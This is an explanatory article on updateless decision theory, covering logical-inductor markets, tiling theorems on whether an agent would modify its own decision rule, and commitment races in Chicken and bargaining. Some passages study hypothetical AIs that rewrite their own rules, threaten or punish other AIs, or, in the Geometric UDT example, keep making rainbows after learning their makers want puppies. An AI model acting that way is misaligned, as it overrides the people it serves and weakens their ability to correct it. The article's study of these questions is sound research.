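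An agent can now calculate what its earlier self would have believed about a sentence it had never considered. Suppose that on day 1,000 the agent wants its day-20 price for a 500-symbol sentence, which it didn't calculate on day 20. It can calculate that price on day 1,000 by solving for floors 1 to 500 for each of days 1 to 20. This requires 10,000 fixed points, plus any needed to work out winnings from higher floors. Early policy selection, by contrast, reruns an ordinary inductor for 20 steps and can recover only the prices that were on that inductor's list.

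Appel allows sentences to be batched by something other than length, as long as each batch contains at least one sentence but only finitely many, and depends on only finitely many other batches. Leftover money must always have a higher batch to go to. Prices may not depend on later days, and each day needs a lowest batch where the bank can pay out. For example, a designer could merge the first 100 batches so that the prices of all sentences with up to 100 symbols could respond to one another.

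This makes each price computable, but not quick to compute. With an alphabet of just ten symbols, floor 20 could have as many as 10²⁰ rooms, and the market would have to price all of them before moving on to floor 21. Appel limits the time each trader spends on a sentence, but solving for the prices takes much longer. Traders can also read one another's results in the prices on lower floors, so the market's prices may reflect facts that no single trader could work out. Limiting each trader's time therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the prices won't reflect the value of a distant digit.

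### Problems with the layered market

Traders in this market can't correct some inconsistencies that they could correct in an ordinary inductor. Suppose a share in the agent's utility costs 40 cents today, but the market's expected price for next month is 60 cents. In an ordinary inductor, a trader can buy the share for 40 cents, sell a matching set of bets on the later price for 60, and keep 20 cents whatever happens. Traders looking for such a guaranteed profit, called a Dutch book, push the two prices together.

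In the hotel, the sentence about next month's price is longer, so its room is on a higher floor. A trader betting on the cheaper share can't see the 60 cents, so the gap can remain. Merging the lower floors would help with short sentences, but this kind of correction has to stop at some length. Appel had used a Dutch book of this sort to argue that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow his decision rule, but he found no way to make the argument work in the new market.

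It also costs traders too little to claim that an action has a large influence. If nobody else is betting on a sentence, a trader can push its price almost anywhere for a fraction of a cent. A few foolish traders could therefore move the early market's prices to imply that the agent's actions in thousands of later situations would affect what happens at the start. The agent would then keep deferring to the early market, and the traders would lose almost nothing for being wrong.

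Appel suggests replacing these bets with auctions, in which a trader must put down a large sum to claim a large influence and gets the money back only the next day. If a claim of 0.01 costs $1, a trader with $50 could claim a total influence of at most 0.5 on any one day, spread over any number of situations. This would put the kind of limit on influence that keeps an agent from deferring too often, but Appel hadn't worked out how to build the auctions into the market.

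Very long sentences remain a problem. A trader that always carries its money upstairs never gets it back. The bank can check only finitely many floors, so it has to assume that the trader has wasted the money on a floor it can't yet see. Careful traders therefore leave some money behind as they climb. A trader that starts with $1 million and leaves half its money on each floor will reach floor 21 with less than $1. A more patient trader can save its money for the higher floors and set absurd prices there, because the careful traders have too little left to oppose it.

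A trader could instead climb a very long way and then buy a long, obviously true sentence to get its money back. But the bank may take a very long time to prove that sentence. If a trader that climbs to floor 2ᵐ on day m has to wait until day 2ᵐ for its money, it will be active on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and then not again until a day whose number has 19,729 digits. It can therefore keep prices sensible on distant floors only very rarely.

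Appel was confident that, in the long run, the market on day n could assign good prices to sentences of length up to any fixed multiple of n, and thought this could probably be extended to any fixed power of n. Beyond that, pricing longer sentences well means having good prices on fewer days.

This problem mostly doesn't arise for Omega's questions about pi, because even a very distant digit can be described briefly. The agent's own circumstances may take much longer to describe. After a million yes-or-no observations, specifying its situation could take a million symbols, and its day-20 self can't be expected to have sensible beliefs about a sentence that long. Appel concludes that an early self's claims of influence must fade for situations far in the future. The agent can then ignore what its earliest selves would have thought and ask a more recent one.

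Appel planned ten posts on UDT1.01 and published five between late March and mid-April 2024. His series page, under the name Diffractor, lists only those five and places the algorithm in the planned eighth post. LessWrong's list of posts on updateless decision theory includes one from February 2026 but no sixth post in the series.

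## Whether a bounded updateless agent would keep its own decision rule

The main reason for wanting an updateless agent was reflective consistency, but the argument for it came from comparing agents in a single coin game. Demski and colleagues ask whether an updateless agent would keep its decision rule in general, and prove that it would under certain assumptions. However, the agent in their proofs has unlimited computing power, and their plan for a bounded agent still depends on conjectures.

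### Trust between an agent and its later self

Demski and colleagues treat an agent's earlier and later selves as two parties. The earlier self trusts the later self if it could modify the later self but doesn't prefer to. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

A property rarely tiles on its own. Suppose an AI avoids harming people because its decision rule gives great weight to harm. If the AI would prefer a different rule, the argument that it will keep avoiding harm no longer works. Researchers therefore usually have to show that a whole design tiles, including everything their argument relies on.

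One agent can also trust a different agent in this way. A person who relies on an AI has to consider whether they would want to change its decisions. An AI that is content to let people modify it or switch it off trusts them in the same sense. Demski and colleagues hope that tiling theorems will help with both cases, but think this is a long way off.

Earlier work studied agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent would let its successor act freely only if it could prove that the successor's proofs were reliable. Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble at Troll Bridge, prevents this when both use the same axioms, because the agent would have to find all the successor's proofs itself. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents tile. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem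 for UDT before their own.

### An agent that chooses its whole policy

The formal model divides actions into ordinary and self-modifying ones. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a fixed way to certain observations. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so.

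This makes it possible to remove self-modification from any policy. One replaces each self-modifying action with its twin and writes the forced responses directly into the policy. The result is the effective policy, which has the same outward behavior. In the mugging, suppose the robot can rewire itself the evening before the toss so that it will pay on heads:

| The evening before | Planned response to heads | What it does on heads | Expected value |
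|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend to rewire | Pay | Pay | $45 |
| Pretend to rewire | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |
| Rewire itself to pay | Pay | Pay | $45 |
| Rewire itself to pay | Refuse | Pay | $45 |

Rewiring is worth $45, but so is pretending to rewire and then paying. An updating agent can't follow the policy in the top row, because it will refuse to pay when it sees heads. UDT 1.1 can follow that policy, so it gains nothing by rewiring itself.

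The general theorem assumes only what Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness, the condition that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that includes none, and which is therefore its own effective policy. By Policy Fairness, the original policy and its effective policy have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 ranks whole policies by expected utility, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

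Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because even an ideal agent would solder its own circuits if somebody paid $50 to every robot with freshly soldered circuits. The theorem also doesn't cover cases like Appel's example, where Omega rewards inductor A but not inductor B even though they act alike.

The model also allows only self-edits that always work and that force particular responses, whatever the policy was before. Demski and colleagues have to rule out sets of edits that overwrite one another in endless loops, because a policy with such edits would have no definite effective version.

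They find the theorem unsatisfying because one large calculation chooses every response, leaving the agent no separate later decision to trust. The agent could repeat the calculation each time it acted, but it still wouldn't do any real reasoning about its other selves. A realistic agent can't settle everything in advance and has to do some new thinking in each situation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who began this line of research in 2013, therefore proposed the Vingean Principle, under which a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do. The agent has to base its trust on more general knowledge about that self.

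The same principle counts against relying on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein used them to work out how an agent could have beliefs about agents like itself. *Seeking Collaborators* points out that trust is easy for an agent that can foresee everything another agent will do, and that nobody can build a reflective oracle.

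The theorem also holds for any prior, however bad. The agent that paid Omega $10 every week over the same coin toss would see no reason to change its rule, because it would judge the change by the same prior that led it to pay. Tiling therefore doesn't guarantee that the rule an agent keeps is a good one.

### An agent that chooses one action at a time

UDT 1.0 is a better test of trust because it chooses a response to one observation while still uncertain about its responses to others. But it sometimes has good reason to change itself. In the button game, an agent that is three-quarters sure it will press red on the other try values red at $3.75 and green at $2.50. If on the first try it can also press green and rewire itself to press green on the second, it will do so, because that option is worth $10.

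Demski and colleagues first assume Policy Coordination to exclude such cases. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must rate each action in that policy at least as highly as the action it would take itself. The agent in the button game violates this because always pressing green is the best policy, but the agent rates green below red.

If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose it strictly preferred a self-modifying action m on some observation and took it. The effective version of its policy, which takes an ordinary action in place of m, would be exactly as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the agent would then have to rate that ordinary action at least as highly as m, which contradicts the strict preference.

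Demski and colleagues don't think much of this proof either. The agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it considers its own decisions good, and they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They therefore prove a further theorem in which the agent reasons about how it makes decisions. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is an ordinary action.
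- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as pretending to take it when the agent was going to give the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Take the best pair of responses to two observations. If the agent knows only that its second response will be the one from the best pair, it must still expect to do at least as well as that pair does.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it rates highest by itself is also the one from the best pair.
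- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

The proof compares a self-modifying action m with the ordinary actions the agent could take instead. Suppose the agent observes o, and m would commit it to responding to another observation, k, with c. Let a be any ordinary action in response to o, and b any response to k.

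1. E[ u | m on o ] = E[ u | pretend to do m on o, and c on k ], by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the maximum over a of E[ u | a on o, and c on k ], because pretending is one of the ordinary actions.
3. That is at most the maximum over a and b of E[ u | a on o, and b on k ], because c is one of the possible responses to k.
4. That is at most the maximum over a of E[ u | a on o, and on k the response from the best pair ], by Faith in Joint Argmax.
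5. That equals the maximum over a of E[ u | a on o, and on k the response UDT 1.0 rates highest ], by Action Coordination.
6. That equals the maximum over a of E[ u | a on o ], by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent already knew it would respond to k in this way, so the condition adds nothing.

The last line is the value of the best ordinary action, so m can't be better. As the Vingean Principle requires, the agent reaches this conclusion without working out what it will do on observing k.

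An earlier version of the proof used a stronger assumption in place of Action Coordination, that learning one of the agent's responses never changes which of its other responses is best. That assumption fails in the button game whatever the agent believes, because red is best if the other press was red and green is best if it was green. Action Coordination fails there only if the agent is pessimistic about its other press. It holds if the agent gives red a probability below two thirds, because the agent then rates green highest on both tries, and green belongs to the best pair.

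Steps 5 and 6 rely on the fact that supposing something the agent is already certain of changes nothing. This holds only for actions to which the agent gives nonzero probability. For any other action, E[ u | a on o ] is undefined, and the problem Garrabrant found with untaken actions returns. Occasional exploration would give every action some probability, but then the agent would not always take the action it rates highest. In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, exploration steps break a similar argument for this reason, although that argument also needs its conditional expectations to be well defined.

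### Knowing how good a move is before finding it

Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest of the five assumptions for a bounded agent to meet. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Suppose an agent has to make a chess move on Tuesday. An hour's calculation would show that its own beliefs give the best available move a 70% chance of winning. On Monday, before doing this calculation, it knows only that it will play whichever move it ends up rating highest. Based on its record in similar games, it gives that move a 60% chance. This estimate is sensible, but Faith in Joint Argmax requires at least 70%. Step 4 of the proof therefore fails, and the proof no longer rules out that the agent would prefer to fix Tuesday's move on Monday. In practice it couldn't choose the move well on Monday, because it doesn't yet know which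 move has the 70% chance.

The agent has to either know the exact value of a choice it hasn't made yet or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues think this almost violates the Vingean Principle. The agent's estimate of how well it will do has to be as good as if it had foreseen its own move, even though it doesn't need to foresee it.

An agent can also satisfy the assumption by overestimating its later performance. In this example, an agent that always expected its later moves to win 99% of the time would satisfy it, but would leave its later self alone out of unfounded confidence.

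The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues described a consistent way to do this in 2013, but their system isn't computationally feasible. Logical inductors can reason about their own prices, so they are a natural replacement, though their guarantees hold only in the long run.

Limited Self-Modification is easier to relax. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem would allow much larger edits, but that some limit would remain for an agent that learns from experience. If an edit permanently changes how the agent responds to infinitely many observations, the agent will never see all of the edit's consequences, so it can't learn whether the edit was good.

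### A logical inductor that learns like a Bayesian

To extend the theorem to bounded agents, Demski and colleagues start from logical induction and treat the agent's complete price list as its observation. An ordinary inductor has no considered probability for a sentence long enough to spell out the list, so they need a way around this problem.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished answer, Bayesian logical induction, uses this gap. Eisenstat calls a sentence small on a given day if the inductor gives it a real price that day, and large otherwise. If the line between small and large is in the right place, one can set the prices of large sentences arbitrarily and efficient traders still can't exploit the market. One can therefore choose prices that make changes in the inductor's beliefs look like Bayesian updates.

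The construction starts from an inductor whose prices already obey the basic laws of probability each day. This excludes the early inductor that gave 12% to "φ and ψ" and 1% to ψ. It then sets the agent's probabilities as follows:

1. For a small sentence, the probability is the inductor's own price, slightly rounded.
2. If the agent supposes that a certain list will be its price list on some later day, its probability for any sentence becomes the price on that list.
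3. If it supposes lists for several later days, it uses the latest one.
4. Its probability for a sentence today is the average of the prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely it considers each list.

For example, suppose that today's price for "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" is 50 cents. By tomorrow the inductor may have calculated the digit and found it odd, or found it even, or it may not have got round to it. The three possible lists then price the sentence at $1, $0 and 50 cents. The fourth condition becomes:

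P(odd list) × 1 + P(even list) × 0 + P(unchanged list) × ½ = ½

One solution gives the odd and even lists 45% each and the unchanged list 10%. If the inductor then finds that the digit is even, the agent's probability for "odd" drops from ½ to 0. Conditioning today's probabilities on tomorrow's list being the even one also gives 0. The agent could therefore plan for the result of calculating a digit as it would for any other observation, such as seeing dark clouds.

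An agent with these probabilities can evaluate the policy of paying in the mugging if it has the even list. The policy loses $10 on the even list and earns $100 on the odd list. Each list has a probability of 45%, so the policy's expected value over the two lists is $40.50, compared with zero for refusing.

But the equation has other solutions, including one that gives the unchanged list a probability of 100%. The agent can always satisfy Eisenstat's conditions by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then give both the odd and even lists a probability of zero and have no reason to prefer paying. When the digit turned out to be even, it would have to condition on something it had considered impossible. Its small beliefs would probably contradict this certainty too, because logical inductors learn that their prices change. Demski and colleagues conclude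 that the construction is incomplete and needs more conditions on large sentences.

They also leave out some technical details. Rounding keeps the number of possible price lists finite, but the rounding has to become finer quickly or traders could exploit it. Even with prices in whole cents, 100 sentences have more than 10²⁰⁰ price combinations, though many of these break the laws of probability. As the inductor learns theorems, it must also eventually learn what its price list was on each day.

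Demski and colleagues suggest avoiding the rounding by replacing the sum over lists with an integral over all lists within a small distance of tomorrow's true one, then letting that distance shrink to zero. As they write it, however, the integral also shrinks to zero, because the region it covers shrinks to a single point. The formula would at least have to divide by the size of that region.

### What the proposal still needs

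An agent arrives at the $40.50 figure only if it believes that Omega rewards it on the odd list when it would have paid on the even one. UDT 1.0 therefore has to suppose "if my price list is this one, I pay" and estimate what would follow. That sentence is large because it contains a whole price list, and Eisenstat's conditions don't determine what the agent should expect from it.

Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further conditions would help. The first is real-value coherence, which requires the expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the expectations. The standard inductor doesn't quite meet this condition. On day 10, it would assign 0.4 to each of two quantities known to be 0.35, but exactly 0.7 to their sum. This error is small and fades with time, but without a condition on large sentences, expectations about a particular price list could disagree by any amount.

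The other condition, universal instantiation, comes from Martín Soto. If an agent believes that something is true of every case, it should believe it of each particular case at least as strongly, even when describing that case takes a very long sentence. For example, if it is 90% sure that Omega correctly predicts its response to every price list, it should be at least 90% sure that Omega correctly predicts its response to the list on which the digit is even. The agent could then learn about Omega from short sentences and apply what it learns to belief states it has never considered.

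No one has shown that these conditions are enough. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of them would let UDT 1.0 work under uncertainty about mathematics, and would lead to tiling theorems that are more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

The conjecture amounts to a second attempt, after a similar plan disappointed Demski and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, Soto and Demski worked on what *Martín Soto CV* describes as new algorithms for logically updateless decision-making. The technical report, written with Appel, came out at a symposium that year, and the CV lists the paper as "coming soon". The project added conditions to logical induction that were strong enough to define a version of UDT. Demski and colleagues write that this version was "not a very good one" and that the project produced no tiling theorem, but they don't explain what was wrong with the version.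 Their present conditions build on that project and on later ideas.

### Learning which promises to believe

A bounded agent might not need to know in advance how good its later choices will be if it can learn this from experience. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that learns from experience to make decisions, without maximising expected utility. For each decision in a sequence, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

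The agent draws on a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each decision and promise a certain reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements. First, its reward estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives, on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends, and the total reward from these tests must fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

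Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it can't bid more than it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and keeps the reward. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 0.6 for certain and a distant binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.8 will win auctions at first. But it earns only 0.5 on average, so it loses about 0.3 per win, and if it starts with 3 it will run out after about ten wins. A hypothesis that recommends the certain 0.6 and promises 0.6 breaks even every time, so it can keep bidding forever.

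Losing hypotheses need further chances because they may become right later, so each one receives a small allowance in every round. In one scheme, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. All the hypotheses together receive less than a fifth of a cent in round 1,000, so bad ones can do little damage. But each one's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so they can always eventually fund another test.

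These tests also handle Garrabrant's choice between 5 and 10. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises its true value will outbid the others, and the agent will receive the promised reward whenever it follows that hypothesis. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 without needing beliefs about the reward it would have received from an option it didn't take.

This matters most when the rewards depend on what the agent chooses. Suppose the first option gives a reward of ½, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option can't exist here. If it knew it would take the first option, it would know that the second would give 1, and would take that instead. An inductive agent learns that it gets ½ whenever it takes the first option and 0 whenever it takes the second, so it nearly always takes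 the first.

The agent can run on a real computer, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if it covers every hypothesis that runs within a certain time limit, it needs more time than that limit allows. Otherwise, some hypothesis could copy the agent's calculation, recommend an option the agent wasn't going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it could never test it. The extra time can grow as slowly as one likes, but the agent still can't include its own decision rule among the hypotheses. It therefore can't learn to trust its rule just by putting it through the auction.

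The theory isn't updateless either. The agent aims for the highest reward in its current decision and ignores the effects on later ones. In most problems with predictors, it acts as an evidential decision theorist would, so it learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. But if Omega's coin has already landed heads, refusing is worth $10 more than paying each time, so the agent will learn to refuse. To make it pay, a designer would have to let it choose policies instead of actions. If it picked a policy before each toss and counted the resulting payoff as its reward, a policy of paying would earn $45 a game on average, and it would learn to pay.

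Two agents of this kind can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. But the theorem that shows this allows many other outcomes, as long as each agent gets more than it could guarantee by itself.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with some randomisation could be used to build such an agent. They leave open whether changing their requirements could make the agent's estimates fit together as an inductor's prices do. Unless the estimates fit together in this way, the agent has no beliefs that could serve as a prior.

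An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, combines this theory with the tiling theorem. It lets the agent underestimate the best pair of responses by some amount ε. The proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so a self-modifying action can then beat the best ordinary one by at most ε, and this step is sound. The agent then tries out pairs round after round, so that ε averages out to zero. This assumes that the rewards from each pair average out to its true value. It also requires one of three conditions: the agent's two responses are independent, its actual response to one observation is best whatever its response to the other, or it commits to trying every pair forever, but more and more rarely. Without that commitment, the note also assumes that the agent's best action is an ordinary one, which is most of what a tiling theorem is meant to prove.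 Even a gap that averages out to zero can be large in rare rounds. The agent could strongly prefer to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which make up only 21 of the first 1,048,576 rounds, and it might need only one of them to replace its decision rule for good.

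## The cost of ignoring what one has computed when other agents do the same

Omega follows a fixed rule, so an agent that ignores a digit of pi doesn't have to worry about what Omega might choose to ignore. But other agents also choose what to ignore, and Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this makes being updateless much riskier.

An agent that expects Omega to make an offer about the trillionth digit of pi faces a trade-off. It has a reason to keep its answer independent of that digit, but it may need the digit for something else. The same is true of every other fact it could calculate. If it knew exactly which situations it would meet, it could plan to use the digit in some and ignore it in others, but it usually doesn't know this.

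The agent could try to learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. Soto thinks the same problem arises in that decision. If the agent makes it after learning that the digit is even, it is like someone who has already seen the coin land heads, and has no reason left to ignore what it knows. If it makes the decision without using what it has learned, it is relying on its early beliefs again.

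In the discussion of Soto's post, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can react to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and admitted that he had caricatured such agents as afraid to learn. But even an agent that is free to calculate anything must decide whether its actions will depend on the results, and no rule for making that decision works for every set of early beliefs. Agents with different early beliefs may therefore make conflicting commitments.

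### A game of Chicken

Suppose Alice and Bob drive straight at each other, and each can either dare (keep going) or swerve. The payoffs below extend an example from Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Alice's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −½, −½ | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Alice works out what Bob will do and then makes her best reply. If he is going to dare, she will swerve, because −1 is better than −10. Bob can predict this, so he dares, and she gets −1. If she instead commits to daring without working out his move, and Bob predicts that, he swerves and she gets 0, so she gains 1 by ignoring a fact she could have calculated.

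Bob can reason the same way. If both commit to daring before working out what the other will do, they crash and get −10 each.

Whether Alice should commit depends on p, the probability that her early beliefs assign to Bob's committing too. Suppose that two players who both calculate first will both swerve. Her options are then worth:

Commit to daring: p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p

Calculate, then reply: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (−½) = −½ − ½p

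Committing looks better than calculating when p is below 1/19, or about 5%. If Alice starts at p = 3%, she values committing at −0.30 and calculating at about −0.52, so she commits. If Bob starts with the same belief about her, he commits too and they crash. If both start at 10%, both calculate first and each gets −½.

Alice could improve her estimate by thinking about Bob longer. But if Bob can predict that she will think before she replies, he has more reason to commit. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

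Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes commitment races among agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. These agents threaten others when they expect to benefit and give in to credible threats. In Chicken, the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins. Who is "first" depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent may feel pressure to do it early, while it still knows very little.

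A commenter on Soto's post didn't see how updateless agents could race, since an agent that calculates its decision is only discovering what it was always going to do. Soto replied that neither agent can finish predicting the other, because each prediction would have to include the other's prediction. Both therefore have to guess how their choice affects the other's. If Alice believed that Bob's move didn't depend on hers, she would have no reason to race.

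Agents that only want to be fair can also make commitments that clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose they must agree on how to divide 100 hours on a machine, or neither gets any time. The first AI can use all 100 hours and the second at most 50. Every hour is worth the same to whoever uses it.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two AIs' gains, which gives each AI 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, here two thirds, so the first AI gets 66⅔ hours and the second gets 33⅓. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, the first demands 66⅔ hours and the second demands 50, for a total of 116⅔, and each punishes the other as a bully.

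Soto argues that superintelligence might not be enough to end commitment races. A more capable AI finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. He thinks it unlikely (below 50%) that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness. The Go analogy shows that he could be right about commitment races, but it doesn't show that the ability to exploit others will grow as fast as the ability to coordinate.

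### Choosing a set of facts to ignore

Soto represents a commitment as the set of facts that the agent's actions won't depend on. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "updateless". An agent that takes an umbrella when it rains because its early self planned to is updateless in the usual sense, but it isn't ignoring the rain in Soto's sense. An agent that ignored every fact would do the same thing whatever happened.

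Suppose there are only three facts: the parity of a digit of pi, Bob's move, and whether a certain number is prime. An agent can commit to ignoring any combination of them, which gives eight possible commitments, from ignoring nothing to ignoring all three. One commitment is more updateless than another if it requires ignoring all the same facts and at least one more. Ignoring both the digit and Bob's move is therefore more updateless than ignoring only the digit. But ignoring only the digit is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only Bob's move, so a single scale can't rank all eight commitments. With 20 facts, there would be 1,048,576 commitments.

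With infinitely many facts, there are more sets of facts than computer programs, so a bounded agent can choose only a set that some program picks out. The program could list the facts to ignore, list the facts to use and ignore the rest, or apply a rule to each fact. One of Soto's two example rules rejects any sentence containing the word "dare". The other runs a copy of the agent's reasoning on each sentence to decide whether the agent should act on it.

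The word filter is easy to predict, but it lets through "Bob won't swerve". The copy would catch that sentence, but the agent can't foresee everything else the copy will accept or reject. The copy also has to read each fact before deciding whether to withhold it, so its decision can reveal the fact. If it reports Bob's move only when Bob is going to swerve, then Alice can infer from its silence that he is going to dare.

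The agent could test a program before committing to it, but the tests are calculations too, and their results may include facts it would have been better off ignoring. At some point, the agent has to stop testing and commit to a program it only partly understands. Early policy selection has the same problem with the choice of f, but there the designer only has to choose how long the agent thinks.

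### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent that commits early may have poor probabilities for the possibilities it has considered, and may have missed others altogether. For example, a player in the middle of a board game might discover a rule they had never heard of. Macé and colleagues call this growth in awareness. It differs from learning the truth value of something the agent had already considered, because the agent is considering something for the first time and may still not know whether it is true.

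A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of a new possibility. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility, then follows the policy that is best according to that prior. It still doesn't update the prior on what it has observed.

In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that knows her policy and moves first. She has considered only a normal predictor, which makes its best reply to her policy. She therefore plans to dare whatever she sees, and expects the predictor to swerve. But it dares. It now occurs to her that the predictor might be "crazy" and dare whatever her policy is. Let c be the prior probability she thinks she should have given to this. From that prior, her policies are worth:

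Dare even if the predictor dares: −10c

Swerve if the predictor dares: −1

She should therefore swerve if c is above 10%. If c is 5%, she should keep daring even though she has just seen the predictor dare, because that policy is worth −0.5. An agent that updated would swerve in both cases, while a closed-minded agent would dare in both.

If c is 20%, a normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. The predictor dares, which makes her think of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version of the agent that won't revise its policy when doing so would let others exploit it. In this game, that agent always dares, which is worth −2 when c is 20%. Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable version because its policy is better according to the more complete prior, and they show that an agent can't always have both properties.

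In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again, with agents now committing to strange strategies to influence one another's priors. One of the three researchers replied that Alice would have wanted to swerve anyway if she had thought of crazy predictors from the start. This shows that Alice has no reason to regret being open-minded, but the other player still has a reason to act crazy before she does.

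This example depends on c, and there is no agreed way to set it. According to Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory one for new possibilities. One popular rule preserves the ratios between old probabilities, so someone who thought rain three times as likely as snow should still think so after the possibility of hail occurs to them. But the rule doesn't specify the probability of the new possibility, which is the number Alice needs.

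In mathematics, it is harder to separate becoming aware of a statement from learning whether it is true. An agent can consider the trillionth digit of pi for the first time without knowing whether it is odd, but the parity of 206,892,346 is obvious as soon as the agent considers the number. Awareness and knowledge also arrive together when an agent thinks of a statement and its proof at the same moment. The agent then has to work out what probability it would have given the statement if it had thought of it earlier. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, the researcher used this example and agreed that nobody knows how to assign such probabilities, but pointed out that every decision theory that relies on a prior over mathematics has the same problem.

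### Revising a bad prior

An agent may also give far too much weight to a possibility it considered from the start. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to living in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents that would refuse Omega's offer on Earth. If the reward is $1,000, paying Omega is worth ½ × $45 = $22.50 and refusing is worth ½ × $1,000 = $500. The agent refuses, and will still refuse after many years on Earth, because it never updates on the evidence that it isn't in Lizard World.

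Demski considers a requirement called Eventual Learning. The agent applies UDT to a prior that gradually takes in its past observations, eventually updating on each one. For example, it might update on anything it learned more than a year ago. If Omega asked for payment every week over the same coin toss, this agent would stop paying after a year. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because its year-old beliefs would still give each side a probability of ½.

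The disadvantage is that the agent isn't fully reflectively consistent, because before the first toss it would want to stop its later self from updating. Demski replies that an agent's wish to bind itself is only as sensible as the prior it is based on. Soto favours a similar design, in which a small agent sets policies for a larger one and also learns, but much more slowly.

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, makes a more concrete proposal. An AI's makers want either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the AI can quickly find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 to makers who want rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 to makers who want puppies. Each possible set of makers also cares just as much about what the AI would have made if they had wanted the other thing. The AI can then compare two policies:

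Always make rainbows: ½ × (100 + 100) + ½ × 0 = 100

Make whatever its makers want: ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95

An updateless AI would make rainbows even after learning that its makers want puppies. Demski's alternative treats the two hypotheses about what the makers want as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. Here, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the AI makes whichever its makers want.

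The method breaks down if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite order. Any policy that does better than the fallback under one does worse under the other, so the product is zero for every policy that does at least as well as the fallback under both. The AI then can't distinguish a policy that improves on the fallback under all the other hypotheses from one that improves on it under none. Demski also chose the Nash solution mostly out of habit, and agents that used different bargaining solutions internally could end up with different priors and therefore different commitments.

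### Acting on calculations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed the much simpler rule that an agent should update on everything it calculates and be updateless only about what it observes. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays Omega when Omega uses a coin toss, and it needs no early beliefs about mathematics, so the problems with logical inductors mostly disappear. In Chicken, it never crashes into an opponent whose move it can calculate. It loses money when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare and accepted the loss.

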